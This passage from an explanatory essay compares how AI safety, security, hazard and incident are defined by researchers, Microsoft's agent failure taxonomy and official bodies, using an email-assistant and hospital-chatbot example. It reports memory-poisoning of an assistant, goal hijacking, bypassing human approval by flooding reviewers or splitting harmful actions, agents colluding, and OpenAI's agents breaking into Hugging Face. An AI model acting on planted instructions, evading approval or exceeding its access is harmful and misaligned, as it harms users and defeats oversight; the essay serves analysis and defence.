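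Forgetting to check memory is a failure mode that an engineer would want to fix even without knowing about the attack. Fixing it made the assistant more reliable but also at least doubled the attack's success rate. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so tests of its ordinary work would not have revealed the problem.

The figures are rough because the test used only ten emails, and the true rate in the first round could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. All ten emails also came after the same planted message, so the experiment measured how often the assistant obeyed a stored instruction, not how often an attacker could get one stored. The researchers recommend requiring outside approval for every change to an agent's memory and checking that a stored memory is relevant and accurate before the agent acts on it. They did not test either remedy on the assistant.

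### Version 2.0 and its seven additions

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* bases the changes on a year of red-team tests against agents in use and on events in the industry. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026. An audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. In 2025, security researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

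| Addition | What happens | Does the definition presuppose an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A compromised outside tool or template contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour | Yes |
| Goal hijacking | Adversarial instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | Yes |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims powers it does not have, and the coordinating agent accepts the claim | Yes |
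| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen that looks innocent to people contains instructions for the agent | Yes |
| Session context contamination | An adversary introduces data early in a session that biases later steps | Yes |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious server or tool description exploits the agent's trust in its tools | Yes |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, its instructions or its rules for asking a human | No |

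Only the last addition can occur without an attacker, since a curious user can prompt the disclosure with a direct question. Even then, the main danger is that an attacker will use the answer.

At least three of the others could happen by accident. The maker of a tool might publish an honest but badly worded description. A user might give a wrong date early in a session, which would distort everything that follows. An agent might be mistaken about its own permissions. Each accident would involve the same weakness as a deliberate attack, but Microsoft's definitions leave these accidents out.

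The choice of evidence probably explains this. Red teams look for attacks, and catalogues of software vulnerabilities record weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Neither source measures how often agents go wrong without an attacker. Microsoft's post also gives no count of tests, and it reports attack success rates only in phrases such as "very high frequency".

The red team still observed failures that were only predictions in the first version. The failure it exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval. Testers sent people so many requests that they approved them without reading, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside input led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

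Four months later, Microsoft warned that agents can be dangerous even without an attacker. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, who wrote that agents will collude "to reach their objectives, without needing to be compromised". In Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*, she also warns that many agents have more access than they need. Microsoft was promoting a product for supervising agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But her description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, a month after version 2.0 appeared.

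None of the six additions that assume an attacker covers the breach at Hugging Face. Of the older entries, excessive agency and insufficient isolation come closest. Bryan and colleagues mention misalignment, but they treat it as an effect of other failures, whereas it was one of the causes of this breach.

### The case for and against a merged list

A single list gives testers one set of things to check, and one repair can address both accidents and attacks. In one example from the 2025 taxonomy, an agent asks a user for permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The taxonomy classifies this as a safety failure called insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent. An attacker can exploit much the same weakness by tricking a user into approving a malicious action, which the taxonomy lists under security as human-in-the-loop bypass. A clearer approval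 screen would help with both, but two teams with separate lists might each leave it to the other.

But an analyst cannot tell from a merged list whether to estimate a probability or study an adversary. Suppose a hypothetical agent with access to confidential personnel files accidentally reveals a file in 1 of every 100,000 answers. If it gives 2,000 answers a day, the company can expect a leak about every 50 days.

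Now suppose an attacker finds a form of request that works 1 time in 50. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If the company blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to 18%, but the accidental leaks continue at the same rate. Withdrawing the unnecessary access would stop both. The entry "incorrect permissions" therefore needs two assessments, one of how often the agent makes the mistake and one of who might provoke it and how many attempts they would get.

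Microsoft could keep the single list and add a column showing whether each failure can begin by accident, through an attack, or both. The 2019 list already separated accidental failures from attacks. Microsoft calls version 2.0 "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells developers to ask under what conditions each failure could occur in their system. Developers who answer that question for both accidents and attacks will recover most of the information that the merged categories leave out.

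### Dividing safety from security by direction or by intent

Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which prevents a system from harming the world around it, from security work, which prevents people or conditions in the world from harming the system. She thinks threat modelling is a poor way to measure the harm an AI model could do, because its purpose is to protect the model. Like Hendrycks, she allows that a threat can be a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. But her definition of a threat is broader than his and does not require intent.

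Both directions apply to the hijacked email assistant. An outsider's message changed how the assistant behaved, which is a security failure. The assistant then sent the company's code to a stranger, which is a safety failure if the harmed party is outside the system. Checks on what enters the memory are a barrier that protects the assistant, while limits on where it can send email protect everyone else. Only the limits on sending would also help if the assistant leaked the code by mistake.

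The direction of harm depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, as it did with the leaking valve. If the company's code counts as part of the system, the leak harms the system and the whole incident is a security matter. If the email contained a customer's medical records, most people would say the leak harmed somebody outside the system.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose a division by intent instead. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks. They want to keep the two separate because each needs its own tools.

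Noise on the line may corrupt Alice's message to Bob, so she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. This catches most random errors, but an adversary called Eve can alter the message, calculate a new checksum and send both. A better checksum would not stop her, so Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Eve cannot produce a valid code for the altered message because she does not know the key.

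The definitions are harder to apply than they seem in the example. When an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and causes a crash, Lin and colleagues call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. But the attacker may have intended the crash, and their definition of safety concerns unintended harm. They could reply that the car's makers did not intend it, but then almost every successful attack is also a safety failure, and intent no longer separates the two fields.

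The table applies the three ways of dividing safety from security to four cases. "Consequence" refers to Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy.

| Case | By consequence | By direction | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent invents a melting point and ruins equipment | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An agent shows a user classified data by mistake | Security | Safety | Safety |
| An attacker's email makes an assistant leak code | Security | Both | Security, which leads to a safety failure |
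| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Both | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face | Depends on whether the agents can intend anything |

Khlaaf's distinction clarifies what each company had to do in the Hugging Face breach, whatever the agents intended. OpenAI had to protect the world from its system, and Hugging Face had to protect its system from the world. The Alice and Bob example is still a good guide to choosing defences. OpenAI's agents adapted to defences, so a barrier built only against random faults would have been of little use, just as a checksum is of little use against Eve.

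## How official bodies define the words

Companies can ignore Microsoft's taxonomy, but some official definitions have legal force and determine whether anybody must report an event. An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. A chatbot on a hospital ward recommends 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should get 5. A nurse notices the mistake before the patient takes the drug. In a second version, the same things happen, but only because an outsider changed 5 to 50 in the chatbot's reference table.

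Under Hendrycks's definitions, recommending the wrong dose is a failure mode, and a chatbot that does this is a hazard to patients. In the second version, the tampering makes the hazard a threat and the outsider a threat actor. Official bodies classify the parts of this case differently.

### ISO/IEC Guide 51: a hazard is a source of harm

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", much as Hendrycks does. It also defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a hazardous event as an "event that can cause harm". In the ward example, the unreliable chatbot is the hazard, a patient whose treatment depends on it is in a hazardous situation, and the recommendation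 of 50 milligrams is the hazardous event.

The nurse matters too. Guide 51 defines risk as Hendrycks does, but it counts the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of the probability. Suppose staff ask the chatbot for 10,000 doses a year, 1 answer in 500 is dangerous, and nurses miss 1 dangerous answer in 20. The expected number of patients who get a dangerous dose is

10,000 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 1 a year.

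Without the nurses it would be 20. The same chatbot is therefore riskier for someone using it at home, and Guide 51 warns that controls available in a workplace may be missing there.

The tampering does not change any of these labels, because none of the guide's 16 defined terms refers to an attacker. The closest is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. This term fits a nurse who enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms better than it fits an intruder.

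### NIST: a threat without an enemy

US federal agencies assess the security of their information systems with NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. Its definition of a threat begins with "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the nation. Threat sources include hostile attacks, but also human error, hardware and software failures, and natural disasters. In the guide's example, the same "threat event", a server going offline, can be caused by an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

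The definition also requires the damage to come through unauthorised access to information, its destruction, disclosure or modification, or denial of service. The outsider's change to the table on the ward clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that reads a correct table and still answers "50" has not altered, leaked or blocked anything. An assessor could call this a software failure, which is on the list of threat sources, but would have to stretch the definition of a threat to include it. The definition fits systems that store and transmit information better than systems that generate it.

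In NIST's guide, attacks and accidents are both threats, but assessors estimate their likelihood differently. They base the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of other events on historical records and similar data. The guide uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their timing, target, resources or method in response to a defence.

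Usage varies even within NIST. NIST's *threat source*, an entry in its online glossary, collects definitions from many of its publications. One treats the term as a synonym for "threat agent", while another includes natural disasters and technical failures. A third defines a threat source in the words the 2012 guide uses for a threat, so the cause and the event share a definition.

### The OECD: a near miss is a hazard

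The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to record AI accidents in compatible ways. After reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, Perset and Aranda (2024) set out the OECD's proposed definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which any of these "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

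The paper counts near misses as AI hazards, so the wrong dose qualifies. If the dose could have killed the patient, it is a "serious AI hazard". The tampering version gets the same label because the definition covers malfunctions regardless of cause.

Under Guide 51, the hazard is present for as long as the ward uses the chatbot, whereas the OECD's definition allows a hazard to be a single event. Perset and Aranda blur this difference by including elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context, as well as AI-related risks, among hazards. A hospital counting its AI hazards could reasonably report either one unreliable chatbot or 20 dangerous recommendations.

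The distinction between a hazard and an incident is also not always clear, because the OECD's list of harms includes psychological harm to people and financial harm to organisations. If the patient found out and was badly frightened, or the hospital had to pay for an investigation, somebody could argue that the near miss had become an incident even though nobody took the drug.

### The EU, the International AI Safety Report and MLCommons

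The EU's AI Act defines risk much as Guide 51 does. The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the OECD's idea of a hazard. In the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reproduce, an incident or malfunction counts only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. The list includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The nurse prevented the harm, so neither version is a serious incident under this definition.

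The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies risks rather than single events. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose without any tampering has malfunctioned. The tampering case is harder to place because "malicious use" suggests a person who uses AI to do harm, whereas this outsider harmed an AI system, which then malfunctioned. If nurses trusted the chatbot so much that they stopped checking doses, that would resemble the report's systemic risks, which include risks to human autonomy.

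MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, has no official standing, but its AILuminate benchmark has spread another meaning of "hazard" among AI developers, in which a hazard is a type of harmful content. The benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots with prepared prompts in 12 "hazard categories", including violent crimes, hate and specialised advice, which covers medical advice. Khlaaf similarly gives a language model's biased output as an example of a hazard. AILuminate tests a model's answers and does not record events on a ward. It would also not detect the outsider's change, because it does not use the hospital's reference table.

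| Vocabulary | The chatbot errs by itself | An outsider changed the table |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Failure mode of a hazardous system | Threat |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Hazardous event | Hazardous event |
| NIST's 2012 guide | Threat event only on a generous reading | Threat event with a hostile source |
| OECD | AI hazard, serious if the dose could kill | AI hazard, serious if the dose could kill |
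| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malfunction | Malfunction with a malicious cause |
| AILuminate | Belongs to the hazard category "specialised advice" | Belongs to the same category, but the test would not detect the tampering |

### Who would hear about the near miss?

Guide 51 is for people who write standards, and NIST's guide is for people who assess risks. Neither requires a hospital to report a wrong dose. The OECD's definitions do not require reporting either, unless a government writes them into law.

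The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities once its rules for such systems apply. Near misses fall outside that duty. But the Act also requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it, and to inform the supplier and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety. Twenty wrong answers in a year should give a hospital reason to think so, even if one might not.

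Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, a medical device malfunction can be a serious incident if it "might have led" to a death or a serious deterioration in somebody's health. Software that recommends doses for individual patients is probably a medical device, so its manufacturer would apparently have to report the near miss if somebody at the hospital told the manufacturer. The AI Act largely leaves such cases to the medical rules and requires a separate report only if fundamental rights are at stake. The same wrong dose can thus be a serious incident under one EU law but not under another.

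Tampering may bring in another authority. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, for example by destroying the data's integrity. Hospitals covered by the directive have to report significant incidents, and an incident can be significant because of the damage it could cause. The nurse protected the patient, so the event is a near miss for patient safety, but it is a completed incident for data security because the outsider had already altered the table.

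A hospital often cannot tell at first whether the chatbot made a mistake or an intruder altered a table. If it assumes a mistake, it may contact only the manufacturer, and the cybersecurity authority will not hear of an intruder who could be altering tables at other hospitals.

### Why two databases can show opposite trends

Researchers don't agree on the word "incident" either. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses it for events that "did or could have caused harm". The AI Incident Database also counts near-harm as an incident, although two people who helped develop it, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute, contributed to the OECD's definitions.

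Suppose the chatbot makes 20 dangerous recommendations in its first year. Nurses catch 19, and the one they miss seriously injures a patient. In the second year, staff use the chatbot twice as often. It makes 40 dangerous recommendations, and nurses catch them all.

| What is counted | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents (OECD) | 1 | 0 |
| AI hazards (OECD), counting each near miss | 19 | 40 |
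| Serious incidents (EU AI Act) | 1 | 0 |
| Incidents (Wei and Heim) | 20 | 40 |

The OECD's incident count measures harm to patients, so a health minister who followed it would see the problem disappear. Wei and Heim's count is also correct, but it would show the problem doubling because it measures how often the chatbot endangers patients.

An analyst can convert one count into the other if the databases record harm and near-harm separately, since 1 + 19 = 20. An analyst cannot separate the two if a database publishes only their total.

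Shared definitions would not solve the problem of how databases find their cases. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the organisation's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from public sources in real time. News stories and court decisions give only a partial picture, as NRAT, Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, notes in its account of the OECD's February 2026 analysis of incidents and hazards in the media. A patient's death may reach a newspaper, but a dose that a nurse corrected almost certainly won't. In the example, a news-based monitor would probably record one incident and no hazards in the first year, and nothing in the second. A database that relied on confidential reports from nurses could record all 60 events.

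The OECD followed its definitions with *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). A common form makes individual reports easier to compare, but the number of incidents reported also depends on who has to report and whether they fear blame.

Wei and Heim treat the policy goal as one of seven dimensions in the design of a reporting system. The goal affects how important near misses are. A regulator who mainly wants to punish companies for injuries can manage without them, but one who wants to prevent injuries needs them, because on this ward the first year's 19 near misses contain far more information about the chatbot's mistakes than the single injury does.

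### International standards in late 2026

Many product safety standards are based on Guide 51, which predates today's chatbots. ISO/IEC began a periodic review of it in October 2024, but the 2014 edition was still the most recent in August 2026.

Standards for managing AI risk define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard from 2018, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that may be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management from 2023, builds on ISO 31000. By that definition, the possibility that the chatbot saves the hospital money is also a risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51's definition for advanced AI because ISO 31000 is mostly about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the harm from AI may fall on the rest of society. A supplier could follow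 the ISO guidance carefully without estimating the probability and severity of harm to patients, which is what "risk" means in the AI Act.

Khlaaf also warns against confusing risk management frameworks with risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company that meets them has procedures for dealing with risk, but its compliance does not show how often its chatbot recommends a fatal dose.

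Functional safety, which means protection against dangerous malfunctions, has less settled guidance for AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes methods for using AI in safety-related functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for certifying a product.

The IEC has also extended Guide 51. Its Guide 127, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system*, covers systems in which safety depends on collaboration. It reached the publication stage on 29 January 2026, according to IEC (2026). The guide leaves medical devices to ISO/IEC Guide 63 and refers to IEC Guide 116 for cyberattacks that could injure people. Committees writing standards for hospital equipment therefore have to combine advice from several guides.

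### One vocabulary or several?

Different meanings can leave gaps in the law. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) imagines academics who call for regulation of "AI safety" and assume the term includes attacks. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security then write rules about accidents alone. Neither group has made an obvious mistake, but the rules would not cover the outsider who changed the dose table. The OECD similarly argues that regulators in different countries need common definitions to work together, though it lets each country decide which incidents and hazards to regulate.

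Translating terms between fields is also error-prone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, suggests that Guide 51's "hazardous event" is analogous to what alignment researchers call a "threat model". The analogy is loose because the chatbot's recommendation of 50 milligrams is a hazardous event, whereas a threat model would explain how the chatbot came to make it and how harm could follow.

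The case for separate vocabularies is that different terms call for different working methods. A hospital can use last year's records to estimate how often the chatbot will misread a correct table, but those records are little help in predicting the outsider's next move. Qi and colleagues note that nuclear experts have long negotiated separate treaties on safety and security, though the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently encouraged the two communities to share more knowledge.

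Replacing established terms would also make it harder to compare figures over time. If medical regulators adopted the OECD's narrower meaning of "incident", near misses would move to another category, so incident totals would fall and comparisons with earlier years would need correction.

Separate vocabularies work badly when nobody knows which field an event belongs to. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between accident and attack, such as users who try to make a chatbot misbehave out of curiosity. The nurse's difficulty is more basic, because she sees only a dose ten times too high. On a good report form, she would record the recommended dose, the correct dose, the time, and whether the patient took any of the drug. The hospital's technical staff could add whether the table had changed and who had access to it. Each authority could then apply its own definition to those facts, and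 the nurse would not have to decide whether she had seen a hazard, a threat or an incident.
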